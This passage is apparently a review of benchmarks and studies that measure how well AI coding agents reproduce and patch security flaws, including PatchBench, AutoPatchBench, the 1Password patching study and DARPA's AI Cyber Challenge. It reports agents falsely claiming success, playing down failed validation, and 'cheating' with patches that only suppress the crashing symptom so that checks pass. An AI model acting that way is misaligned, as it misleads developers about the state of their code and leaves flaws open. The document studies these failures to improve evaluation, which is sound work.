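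One of the 89 involved HarfBuzz, a library that arranges letters on the screen. The reported flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input exposed a different flaw, an unchecked index in the code for another font format. The input passed because the repaired version happened to fix that flaw too.

Ding and Wu also counted the faulty tasks that depthfirst had complained about and found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 205 of them, a flaw that fits the description is still present in the supposedly repaired version, so a correct answer may crash both versions and fail. In another 110, the description and the fix both concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report. Passes for the wrong flaw were much more common in the inconsistent tasks (50 of 234 passes) than in the rest (39 of 1,052).

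These counts are provisional. A language model did most of the sorting, and experts settled its disagreements and checked a sample of the rest. The verdicts on which flaw an input triggered still need independent confirmation. The first three stages of CyberGym-E2E avoid this problem because their scoring uses neither a description nor the developers' fix.

When agents report flaws in prose, someone has to read the reports and judge whether they identify the right flaw. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) covers 265 cases in which an agent reviews a change to a program. A finding counts only if it explains what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition fails. Reporting a different bug nearby doesn't count, even if that bug is real. This strictness matters because agents often wrote almost the same warning about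 a flawed change and its corrected version. A reader who saw only the first warning would think the agent had understood the problem.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with known bugs in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg. The agents were told which file to read, but they tended to settle early on a plausible bug that wasn't the target. Most of the findings that passed a validation step didn't match the target bug. The paper recommends that researchers publish the number of attempts, candidates and wrong-target findings along with the successes, because a long search can look impressive if they report only its best result.

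### Why runs fail, and what a second attempt adds

Shi and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen runs by Opus 4.5 to see what went wrong. In some runs, the agent found the right part of the code but could not work out how bytes in the input reached it. Others required specialised knowledge, such as of processor emulation or cryptography. Sometimes the agent filled its working memory with long program outputs or whole files. In other runs it gave up after a few failed ideas, or stopped reasoning about the code and submitted more or less arbitrary inputs.

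The team attributes some of the agents' early stopping to vague descriptions of the flaw, which again leaves it unclear how much help the agents had. They don't report how common each problem was, so it is hard to tell which improvement would help most. They suggest better search tools and specialised sub-agents but tested neither in these runs.

In some failed runs, the agent falsely reported success. Besides the agents that announced a working patch without checking it, some emphasized the intermediate steps that had worked and played down the failed validation. These reports can't raise a benchmark score, because a program does the scoring, but they could easily mislead a developer who reads the agent's closing summary and doesn't run the PoC and the tests.

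After failing a task, the agent tried again from scratch, with a summary of its first attempt, an analysis of the files it had produced and an explanation of why they had failed. With no cost cap, the second attempt raised the end-to-end success rate from 34.1% to 41.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Sonnet 4.5. It solved about 11% of the tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed and about 5% of those that Sonnet 4.5 had failed.

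Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to the feedback. They say that agents that retry without it overwhelmingly fail again because they repeat their mistakes, but the paper gives no figures for those retries. In the earlier CyberGym experiments, the same model solved different tasks in different scaffolds, so some of the gain may have come from trying again.

A security team could give an agent much of this feedback on its own code, since the first three stages don't require a known answer. Deciding when to pay for another attempt would be harder, because the team couldn't be sure any flaws remained.

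## Why a fix can pass the test and leave the flaw

mruby is a small version of the Ruby programming language that developers embed in other software. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. One past flaw in mruby, CVE-2022-1276, came from a mistake in the compiler but caused a crash in the virtual machine. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, describe how an AI agent stopped the crash and left the mistake in place.

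The compiler and the virtual machine must follow the same rules for passing arguments, the values that a function works on. The compiler puts up to 14 arguments in separate slots and packs 15 or more into a single array. The flaw occurs in a kind of assignment that uses two slots for other values, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. One line of code sets that limit correctly, but a later line compares against 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the virtual machine therefore receives 15 separate values instead of an array, treats one of them as the address of an array, and reads memory it shouldn't.

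The developers corrected the compiler, but the agent added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. The PoC stopped working, but the compiler still produced the wrong instructions. The new check also covered only one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still caused an out-of-bounds read. If the first argument was an array, the check passed, and the virtual machine unpacked that array as if it were the whole list of arguments. The program then continued with the wrong values and gave no warning.

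Le, Shi and Xing (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for the mruby patch, which blocks one route of attack. But a maintainer who accepted it would probably mark the flaw as fixed and stop looking.

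The mruby task comes from SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 C and C++ repairs that accepts any patch that stops the supplied proof of concept. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex scaffold, passed 97.3% of the tasks. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack trace. In 92 tasks, the developers had made their repair outside the functions on the trace, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks changed a function on it.

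The location of an agent's edit is only a hint about the quality of its patch. *RootSink* (2026), a dataset of C and C++ crashes with tested repair locations, warns that a patch may stop the crash and edit the expected place without repairing the cause. Reading the patches gives better evidence. *ContraFix* (2026), which presents a repair system, reports that manual inspection of the system's SEC-bench results found 77 accepted patches that were wrong, of which 44 were incomplete and 33 damaged the program's normal behaviour.

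### How PatchBench chooses tasks and marks patches

PatchBench is a stricter benchmark of 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues took the flaws from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz crashes, and kept only those that developers had repaired in functions absent from the crash stack trace. They also dropped a flaw if the functions running at the crash overlapped too much with those running when the program first reached the repaired code. An agent that reads only the functions in the crash report will therefore miss the code the developers repaired.

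The team then moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the nearby code so that a memorised fix would no longer fit. They also checked every developer's fix by hand, removed unrelated changes and used the result as the reference patch. The manual check was necessary because some recorded fixes don't fix the flaw. In the graphics library Skia, the recorded fix for one buffer overflow only changed how the fuzzing entry point interpreted its input. The old PoC stopped crashing the program, so a before-and-after check would have accepted it as a fix.

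The agent gets the code, the PoC, the sanitizer report, and commands to build the program and rerun the PoC. Its instructions are to fix the underlying cause, but the command for checking its work shows only whether the original crash is gone.

Marking starts with two ten-minute rounds of fuzzing on the vulnerable program. One starts from the PoC and follows the same path through the code, branching off at different points. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. The other is ordinary fuzzing, which covers more of the program but added a median of only four. An input counts as triggering the flaw if it crashes the vulnerable program but not the program with the reference patch, and as harmless if it crashes neither. The agent's patch then has to pass four checks.

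1. None of the crashing inputs may still trigger a sanitizer error.
2. None of the harmless inputs may trigger a new sanitizer error.
3. For each harmless input, the program's output must match that of the program with the reference patch.
4. The patched program must pass every unit test that the reference-patched program passes.

The team modified the fuzzing entry points to record each program's output, which may be decoded values, parsed objects or the contents of a file, depending on the project. They also ran the reference-patched program three times and discarded any input whose result varied between runs.

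These checks can catch both faults in the mruby patch if the fuzzing produces suitable inputs. However, the first check tests only whether the program crashed, so a patch can pass it by rejecting an input that a proper repair would process normally.

### What the extra checks changed

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents and capped spending at $5 per task, or $20 for one system that ran four agents at once. Three of the agents were built for DARPA's contest. The table shows the other eight, which are general-purpose. The third column is the share of tasks in which a patch passed the first check, and the fourth is the share that passed the other three checks.

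| Agent | Original PoC stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Normal behaviour kept | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
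| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |

On average, the 11 agents' fixes passed the original proof of concept (PoC) on 83.1% of tasks and passed every check on 45.3%. A benchmark that only reran the PoC would have overstated the agents' success by a factor of 1.83. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and larger budgets helped very little.

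The stricter marking also changes the ranking. GPT-5 had the fourth-highest score on the original PoC but came eighth on tasks solved, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had stopped far fewer of the original crashes. In the OpenHands scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5 by two points on the original PoC but by 16 on tasks solved.

The "normal behaviour" column is hard to interpret alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than on the original PoC, presumably because an unpatched program still handles most harmless inputs correctly. Only the two kinds of check together show whether a patch works.

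On average, 95.7% of patches caused no new sanitizer errors, 79.9% passed the unit tests, and 75.5% passed the output comparison. Removing only the output comparison raised the solved rate by an average of 8.1 points. Some wrong patches therefore pass both the related-crash checks and the project's own tests.

### Four ways to get it wrong

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original PoC but failed a later check. The most common problem, found in 41 of them, was an incomplete guard near the crash, such as a null-pointer check or an early return. The same problem appeared in 47 of 87 such patches from Claude Code and 39 of 72 from Gemini 3.5 Flash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one list just before the program wrote past the list's end, but other crashing inputs could still carry the same bad values into different lists.

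Sometimes an agent stopped all the known crashes but misunderstood the bug. Assimp, a library for reading 3D models, had a loop that could skip a face of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the face count and layout of the returned model.

Agents also deleted the code that crashed. This can be a good repair if, for example, the program releases the same block of memory twice and the agent removes the second release. But in nDPI, which identifies network traffic, the contest system Buttercup eliminated an overflow by deleting the entire section that extracts information from encrypted connections, so the program lost that feature.

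Less often, a patch rejected valid input because its new condition was too broad. *ContraFix* describes one such patch from its own results, which required three fields of a file header to be on one line. The patch blocked the attack but also rejected valid files whose headers spanned several lines.

Shen and colleagues don't give full counts for the last three patterns, and some patches fit more than one. They read all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and found that none was a correct repair. In 15, the agent had identified the wrong location for the cause, and the other three had conditions that were too broad.

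### Flaws that were not chosen for their distance from the crash

PatchBench includes only flaws that developers repaired outside the crash stack trace, so its percentages don't describe memory errors in general. Only 92 of 300 SEC-bench tasks were of that kind. When the mistake is close to the crash site, a check there is more likely to be the right repair. Dividing GPT-5.4's 87.1% patch-only score on CyberGym-E2E by 1.83 would be wrong, because that benchmark didn't select its tasks this way and already runs the project's tests.

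Its marking is closer to the automatic checks in a study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Zhang and colleagues gave two agents the 63 flaws that the organisers prepared for the final, 40 in C projects and 23 in Java. Each agent received a PoC and a crash log, and its patch had to build, stop the PoC and pass the project's tests. Two reviewers then independently checked the patches that passed, which took two person-weeks in all.

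Claude Code passed the automatic checks on 53 of the 63 flaws, but the reviewers found that it had not correctly repaired 20 of them. MultiRetrieval, an agent built specifically for security patches, passed on 57, of which 26 were not correctly repaired. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The results pool three runs per flaw, so the share of individual patches that were wrong may have been higher.

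Many of the mistakes resemble those in PatchBench. An agent might stop an infinite loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of rounds instead of correcting the condition that should end it. One patch for an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another changed relative links to absolute ones when unpacking an archive, although it only needed to check that they didn't lead outside the target folder. A few patches introduced new bugs, including a memory leak that occurred because the agent deleted the line that released the memory.

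Newer models did better on the same flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and scaffold, using versions available in February. The best repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, and about 20% of its patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The weakest repaired about 36, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong. Team Atlanta compares these results with the 33 correct repairs by Claude Code in the earlier study. That earlier result pooled three runs, while each newer agent ran only once, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

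The team examined 145 wrong patches that had passed the automatic checks. The most common problem was changing the program's normal behaviour (55 patches), followed by suppressing the symptom (38) and adding a check that was too weak (28). Some patches fell into several categories. In 15 cases the agent chose the wrong kind of defence. To fix a flaw in a version of Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols, but the correct repair was to turn it off. Memory checkers and crash replays do little to catch this kind of error, because a reviewer has to know what an attacker could still do with the permitted protocols.

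The contest flaws are also limited as evidence, because most are synthetic and more than half of the 63 are in four projects. But the organisers didn't select them for having a cause far from the crash, and a fifth of the best agent's passing patches were still wrong.

### Using the developers' tests

Expert review is too slow for most benchmarks, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. One is the test that developers often write when they fix a flaw. Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs that had such tests, from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They hid the tests from the agents, then ran them on the finished patches.

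| Model, in the OpenCode scaffold | PoC stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Almost every patch passed the project's existing tests, so those tests did little to separate good patches from bad ones. With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the PoC failed the developers' new tests. From the oldest model to the newest, the pass rate on the new tests rose by about 17 points, compared with about 12 for stopping the PoC. These figures don't really support Le and colleagues' description of the improvement on the new tests as marginal.

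A flaw in PHP shows the difference between the two kinds of test. PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints, and it is supposed to accept a number as one endpoint and a digit written as text as the other. For some mixtures of types, it mistook a number for text and crashed. One patch made the function raise an error whenever either endpoint was not text. The developers' patch instead sent mixed endpoints to the code that handles numbers, and they added a test that gives the function a number and a text digit and checks that it returns the right ten numbers. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but only the developers' patch passes the new one.

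In an earlier study, *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with different repair systems. They tested three systems on 209 flaws in 20 projects. More than 40% of the patches that passed the PoC and the existing tests failed the developers' new tests. Of the patches that passed, over 70% were equivalent in meaning to the developers' own repairs, and the rest had problems such as poor performance or needless complexity. The two studies share authors and the PHP example, so they are not fully independent.

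A patch can remove the flaw and still fail one of these tests. The PHP patch that raises an error stops the crash, but it fails because it breaks something PHP's users rely on, which would be reason enough for a maintainer to reject it. The failure rates in these studies therefore measure how often a patch misses what the developers wanted, and the share of patches that leave a security hole must be smaller.

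Extra help for the agent can also raise the share of PoCs stopped more than the share of fixes that pass the developers' new tests. Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 on the 25 C and C++ bugs with and without instructions for building and testing the project. The instructions raised the share of PoCs stopped from 72% to 92%, but the share passing the new tests only from 28% to 36%. In the Go projects, showing the agent a readable PoC raised the share of PoCs stopped by 26 points and the share passing the new tests by less than seven. These were single runs on small samples, but the pattern makes sense because a PoC shows an agent which crash to stop and gives little information about how the program should behave afterwards.

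### Comparing the inside of two programs

Meta (2025) tried another substitute for expert review in AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ flaws taken, like PatchBench's, from ARVO. After checking the patch against the PoC, AutoPatchBench fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes, then compares it at runtime with the developers' repaired version. The two patches may change different functions, so a script searches up the call chain for a function that leads to both. At that function, it uses a debugger to compare the arguments, return values and local variables in the two programs.

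Meta tested a simple patch generator with several models on 113 easier flaws, each with its cause in a single function. About 60% of the patches stopped the PoC, but only 5% to 11% passed the later checks. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, the share fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. These rates are a poor guide to current agents because the models are old, and the generator received only the functions named in the crash stack trace and could change just one of them. Meta noticed that when it asked the models to try again in the same conversation, they more often "cheated" by removing or altering code just to avoid the crash.

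Shen and colleagues object that AutoPatchBench may reject good patches, since two programs can give the same output while storing different values along the way, so PatchBench compares only the final output. In Meta's own check, accepting bad patches was the more common error. Security experts read 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing and judged only five correct. The automatic comparison accepted all five, along with seven of the 39 wrong ones. But with only five correct patches, it is hard to know how often the comparison would reject a good one written differently from the developers' repair.

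The comparison also can't settle some cases. On some tasks, the crashing input never reached the point in the repaired program where the debugger was set to stop. If the analysis of both programs ran out of time, Meta counted them as equivalent.

### When a correct fix fails

Stricter tests bring the opposite risk, because a test based on one repair may reject others that are just as good. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives an example from ordinary software work, in which the Python testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain raw data. The reference patch displayed the data safely and cut the text to 42 characters. The bug report didn't mention that limit, and the function's normal limit is 240, but the strengthened tests required such details and rejected other correct fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team inspected 500 tasks, found added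 tests of this kind in 53, and revised or removed them.

Security benchmarks have had the same problem. *PatchEval* (2025) adapted some of its tests from the projects' own tests, and the adapted tests were tied too closely to particular patches. Its developers released revised tests for 230 flaws in July 2026. A May 2026 correction to CVE-Bench's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) reported that five security tests had rejected valid repairs. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by three to seven points and left the ranking unchanged.

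The marking software can also fail a correct patch. Le and colleagues describe a run on Fiber, a web framework written in Go, in which the agent repaired the flaw correctly and added its own test. The developers had changed the same test file, so inserting their version caused a conflict, and the marking software recorded a failure. Conflicts like this can affect up to about 32% of cases in a full run. Le and colleagues now restore the test files to their original state before marking.

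These errors are large enough to matter when two agents are a few points apart, but they are much smaller than the gap between stopping a PoC and passing all of PatchBench's checks. PatchBench also sometimes passes incomplete fixes. When the researchers read patches that had passed every check, they found that 7.1% of Codex's left part of the cause in place. Excluding those would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

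A security team repairing a new flaw has no reference patch to compare with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched and unpatched programs on harmless inputs, but a correct repair sometimes has to change the output, as the one in mruby does. The Codex results give a rough idea of what other checks could catch. Fuzzing from the PoC and looking for related crashes would have exposed about 33 of the 81 wrong patches, and unit tests and sanitizer runs on harmless inputs about 30 more. The researchers found the other 18 only because they already had a correctly repaired program.

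## The dispute over 1Password's patching study

In August 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password reported in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading AI models had produced a clean fix in only 26% of attempts on six recent flaws. In September, the security consultancy Trail of Bits reanalysed the same data and found that 86% of the patches it counted had blocked the exploit. The two figures are based on different sets of patches and different tests, and the 26% also depends on grades from AI models that often disagreed with human reviewers.

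### Six recent flaws and 6,480 attempts

The study was the first project of Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's new research team. Mierczuk and colleagues chose vulnerabilities disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each had to be serious, in open-source software and hard to repair, meaning the developers' own fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

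The six flaws were in the Linux kernel (nicknamed Copy Fail), Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, the Java library Spring AI, and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. The Spring AI and Gemini CLI flaws aren't memory errors, so the six included more than the C and C++ crashes that most patching benchmarks use. The Spring AI flaw let an attacker's text reach a component that evaluates expressions as code.

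The team tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Each model made 20 attempts to fix each flaw with every combination of nine prompts and three working modes, for a total of 6,480 patches. The prompts imitated developers who gave the agent varying amounts of information, some of it wrong. Depending on the mode, the agent wrote a patch in one go, revised it with a validator's help, or explored freely.

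Both models also graded each patch, with the model that had written it working in a fresh session, and the team averaged the two grades. The record of each run was checked separately for signs that the agent had looked up the official fix. The team excluded 400 attempts for this reason, leaving 6,080.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw, no other harm (clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
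| Did not fix the flaw | about 49.4% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | about 2.4% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new vulnerability | 2.1% |

The last three rows make up the 53.9% that 1Password counts as failures. The 4.5% of patches that added a vulnerability comes from the paper, and the 2.1% comes from a summary of the study by SANS, a security training organisation. The two approximate figures follow by subtraction. By these grades, the most common failure was leaving the original vulnerability unfixed, and new vulnerabilities were fairly rare.

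The second row includes patches that rejected valid input along with malicious input, or slightly changed how the program read expressions. News coverage treated this group inconsistently. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported a 47% success rate, which is close to the sum of the first two rows.

The clean-fix rate ranged from 3% to 60% across flaws and also depended on the guidance the agent received. According to 1Password's own summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the rate was 31% when the agent received only carefully checked, correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the repair.

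Some of the patches that passed were fragile. More than a third of those in the first two rows blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, both models often escaped certain characters in the user's input so that a malicious string would no longer work. An attacker might still find another string that gets through, so the proper repair was to replace the expression evaluator with a restricted one. If the fragile patches were spread evenly over the first two rows, fewer than 18% of all patches were both clean and sturdy.

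Each attempt, including validation, cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a clean-fix rate of 26%, that is roughly $8 to $11 per clean fix, excluding the cost of having an engineer identify the clean patches.

### What the critics objected to

Trail of Bits published *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* on 15 September. Its main complaint is about the data included in the average. Two of the nine prompts, which supplied 22% of the data, instructed the agent to apply the wrong fix. In one working mode, which supplied 36% of the data, the agent could not build or run code. Both models ran at their default reasoning settings (medium for ChatGPT 5.5, high for Opus 4.8), and the study didn't measure how much the results would have improved at higher settings.

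The average also depends on which flaws were chosen. There were only six, and their results varied widely, so Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the average at about nine percentage points. Running each flaw a thousand times does not reduce this uncertainty, because every run uses the same six flaws. A different six, picked by the same rules, could easily have given an average of 17% or 35%.

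The grading also didn't match the instructions. Agents that received a working exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders then looked for other routes to the same flaw, so an agent could follow its instructions exactly and still fail. Some failures therefore reflect the stopping rule as well as the model's ability, although the patches are still unsafe.

The grading is a more serious problem. In a sample the researchers reviewed by hand, the models' grades of their own patches matched the human verdict across all five categories in 65.9% of cases. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a fierce attack by the blogger Davi Ottenheimer, concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three. That is too harsh for the question most readers care about, whether the original flaw was fixed, because the models agreed with the humans on it 87.7%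 of the time. They agreed only 70.5% of the time on whether a patch had introduced new bugs. When the two models graded the same patches, they gave different outcomes 36.8% of the time.

Copy Fail shows how a flawed reference fix can mislead graders. The graders were told to treat the developers' official fix as correct, but it contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel maintainers corrected in the next change. Mierczuk and colleagues later compared the patches with the corrected code and found the same error in 248 of the 783 Copy Fail patches, only 24 of which the graders had caught. Counting the other 224 would raise the study's overall share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.

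The grading errors in Chrome also made the models look better than they were. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. About 40% of the patches that took the right general approach only moved the problem into a callback, a function that runs later, and the graders passed many of them as clean. In ActiveMQ, the errors made the models look worse. According to Trail of Bits, 8% of the verdicts there penalised a change in behaviour that a correct fix required. The 26% could therefore be too high or too low, though the errors with published counts mostly favour the models.

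Ottenheimer objects that the team documented the Copy Fail and Chrome problems in its own paper but still led with the uncorrected totals. He calls this disinformation and says he is filing a complaint. That charge is hard to accept because the paper openly discloses its errors, but someone who read only the abstract or the news coverage would not have learned about them.

*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises the scholarship of 1Password's study. The study cites 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, and says there is very little prior work in its area. It omits Meta's AutoPatchBench and describes comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review". A short list of references doesn't make the 26% wrong, but a runtime comparison like Meta's could have caught some errors that the models missed when reading the code.

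Bressers (2026), however, praised the study's "very scientific approach" and called it a breath of fresh air in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, a podcast interview with one of the study's authors. The study's strengths include its large number of repeated attempts and its release of every generated patch, which allowed critics to check its work.

### How often do people get it wrong?

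The study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether 26% is worse than an ordinary developer would manage on the same flaws. For comparison, Trail of Bits offered figures from its consulting work between 2024 and 2026. It reviewed clients' first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities in 236 security assessments, and 283 of the fixes (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem.

The 12.5% figure is useful evidence that people also write incomplete fixes, but it doesn't supply the missing baseline. The clients were repairing their own software, had detailed reports from the consultants and knew that somebody would check their fixes. The flaws covered the normal range of difficulty, and the figure counts only incomplete fixes, not fixes that changed the program's behaviour. Trail of Bits says a fair comparison would need the same tasks and working conditions. It also thinks 12.5% may be too low,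 since clients sometimes corrected a mistake informally before the review.

One flaw, the paper's case study, does allow a direct comparison between an agent's patch and a human's. A bug in the web server freenginx let the program destroy a callback before using it. An agent directed by a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that left one of three vulnerable routes open and caused a new crash if a request ended early. The project's maintainer rejected it and wrote a better fix, which closed all three routes but introduced the same crash. Trail of Bits accepts the criticism of its patch.

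### Why both 26% and 86% fit the data

To get its figure, Trail of Bits left out runs whose prompts prescribed a wrong fix and runs in the mode without testing. Like 1Password, it also excluded runs that had apparently consulted the official fix. That left 3,067 patches, about half of the total. It then checked only whether each patch blocked the exploit supplied with the task, and 2,634 did.

The change of test explains more of the gap than the change of sample. A clean-fix rate of 26.0% over 6,080 patches means about 1,580 clean fixes. Even if all of them were among the 3,067 patches that Trail of Bits kept, the clean-fix rate in that group would be 52%. Replacing a strict test with a weak one therefore accounts for at least 34 of the 60 percentage points between the two figures, and almost certainly more, because some of the clean fixes must have come from the runs that Trail of Bits left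 out.

The wrong-fix prompts had an even smaller effect. If none of the patches made under them had been clean, excluding those patches would raise the average only from 26% to about 33%. Using 1Password's 15% clean-patch rate for wrong guidance, the average would rise to about 29%, close to the 31% for fully correct guidance. Bad instructions lower the score, but the models would have done poorly on these six flaws without them.

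There is some doubt about what that 15% measures. 1Password presents it as a clean-fix rate, but Ottenheimer gives 15.2% as the share of patches that fixed the flaw at all under wrong guidance, compared with 65.0% under correct guidance. If Ottenheimer's description is right, the clean-fix rate under wrong guidance was lower than 15%, and wrong guidance reduced it by more than the reported drop from 31% to 15%. The upper limit of 33% holds in either case.

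All these calculations use the models' own grades, so errors in those grades affect the results. But PatchBench showed a similarly wide gap between how often patches stopped a known crash and how often they fully fixed the flaw.

### 1Password's reply and the interests involved

1Password updated the paper on 26 October, and the revision doesn't list Hoodlet as an author. The company kept the 26% figure but now says in its summary that it covers prompts "of mixed accuracy", and it gives the results for correct and incorrect guidance separately. It defends the test conditions as plausible constraints on real developers, who often use default settings, have limited budgets and may misunderstand a bug. It concedes that these constraints may have held the agents back, and next wants to test whether stronger verification would change the results. The summary still leaves out how often the graders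 disagreed with people.

The August paper and the company's current summary also give different versions of the team's hypothesis. In the paper, the researchers expected the models to fail or add a vulnerability more than 30% of the time. In the summary, they expected a success rate above 67%. The results confirm the first prediction and refute the second.

Each side has something to gain. 1Password was launching a research team, and a striking result brought it attention. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the consultancy's partnership with OpenAI, whose model was one of the two tested, and 1Password's paper singled out a patch from that project. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits and says it was also the previous employer of all three of the paper's authors. Ottenheimer has a wider quarrel with 1Password over its executives' conduct. These interests don't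 settle who is right about the data, and the most damaging facts about the grading came from 1Password's own paper.

Wheeler and other contributors to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, address the dispute in a guide for developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. The guide says that the 26% applies only to complex vulnerabilities, a limit that news reports often left out. It calls the 86% "far too generous" because blocking an exploit is not a full repair. For C and C++ flaws more generally, it refers readers to PatchBench.

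The 26% figure is best used as a warning about hard repairs made without expert supervision. It is weak evidence about routine bugs or about models released since the study, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between good and bad guidance is probably more reliable than either rate alone, since the flaws and graders were the same in both cases. It also gives teams a good reason to confirm the cause of a flaw before asking an agent to fix it.

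The 86% figure is relevant to a team that has a working exploit and needs to block it quickly while preparing a proper repair. It doesn't justify merging the patch without review. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that on complex flaws, checking a patch can take as much understanding as writing one, in which case an agent might save an expert very little time. They didn't measure reviewers' time, so the argument is plausible but untested.

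## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest for cyber reasoning systems, which find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws that counted towards the score, and patched 43. DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025.

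Those rates are out of date because the systems relied on older models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. The contest is still informative because it tested whole systems. In CyberGym-E2E or PatchBench, researchers give an agent one flaw in a program they have already built, with a separate budget for that flaw. A contest system had to build the programs, divide its machines and money among many jobs, discard duplicate findings and keep running for six days with nobody to restart it.

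### The jobs and the budget

The final imitated the daily work of a software project on GitHub. The systems received two kinds of search job, according to a later study of the contest by Zhang and colleagues. A full scan imitated a new release and gave the system 12 hours to search the whole codebase. A delta scan imitated a newly merged change and lasted six hours. The changes with a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, so a delta scan gave the system far less code to examine.

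The organisers also sent out 13 alerts of the kind produced by static analysers, which look for suspicious code without running it and are often wrong. Eight of the alerts described real flaws and five were false alarms, and each system had to decide which were which.

The scored jobs used 24 open-source projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code, including curl, Wireshark and systemd. Each project came with fuzzing entry points in the OSS-Fuzz format. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand and modelled them on old ones, so a system couldn't simply recall a published fix. A few were real flaws that nobody had yet reported. Unlike most benchmarks, the competition included some jobs with no planted flaw, though the systems could still look for unknown flaws there.

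Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model credits. Five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model credits. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The teams also had three unscored rounds beforehand to test their systems, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

### How the scoring worked

A proof of concept, which DARPA calls a proof of vulnerability, was worth up to 2 points. A patch was worth up to 6 and a correct verdict on an alert report up to 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline:

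points = full value × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time))

A patch submitted three hours into a full scan therefore earned 5.25 points.

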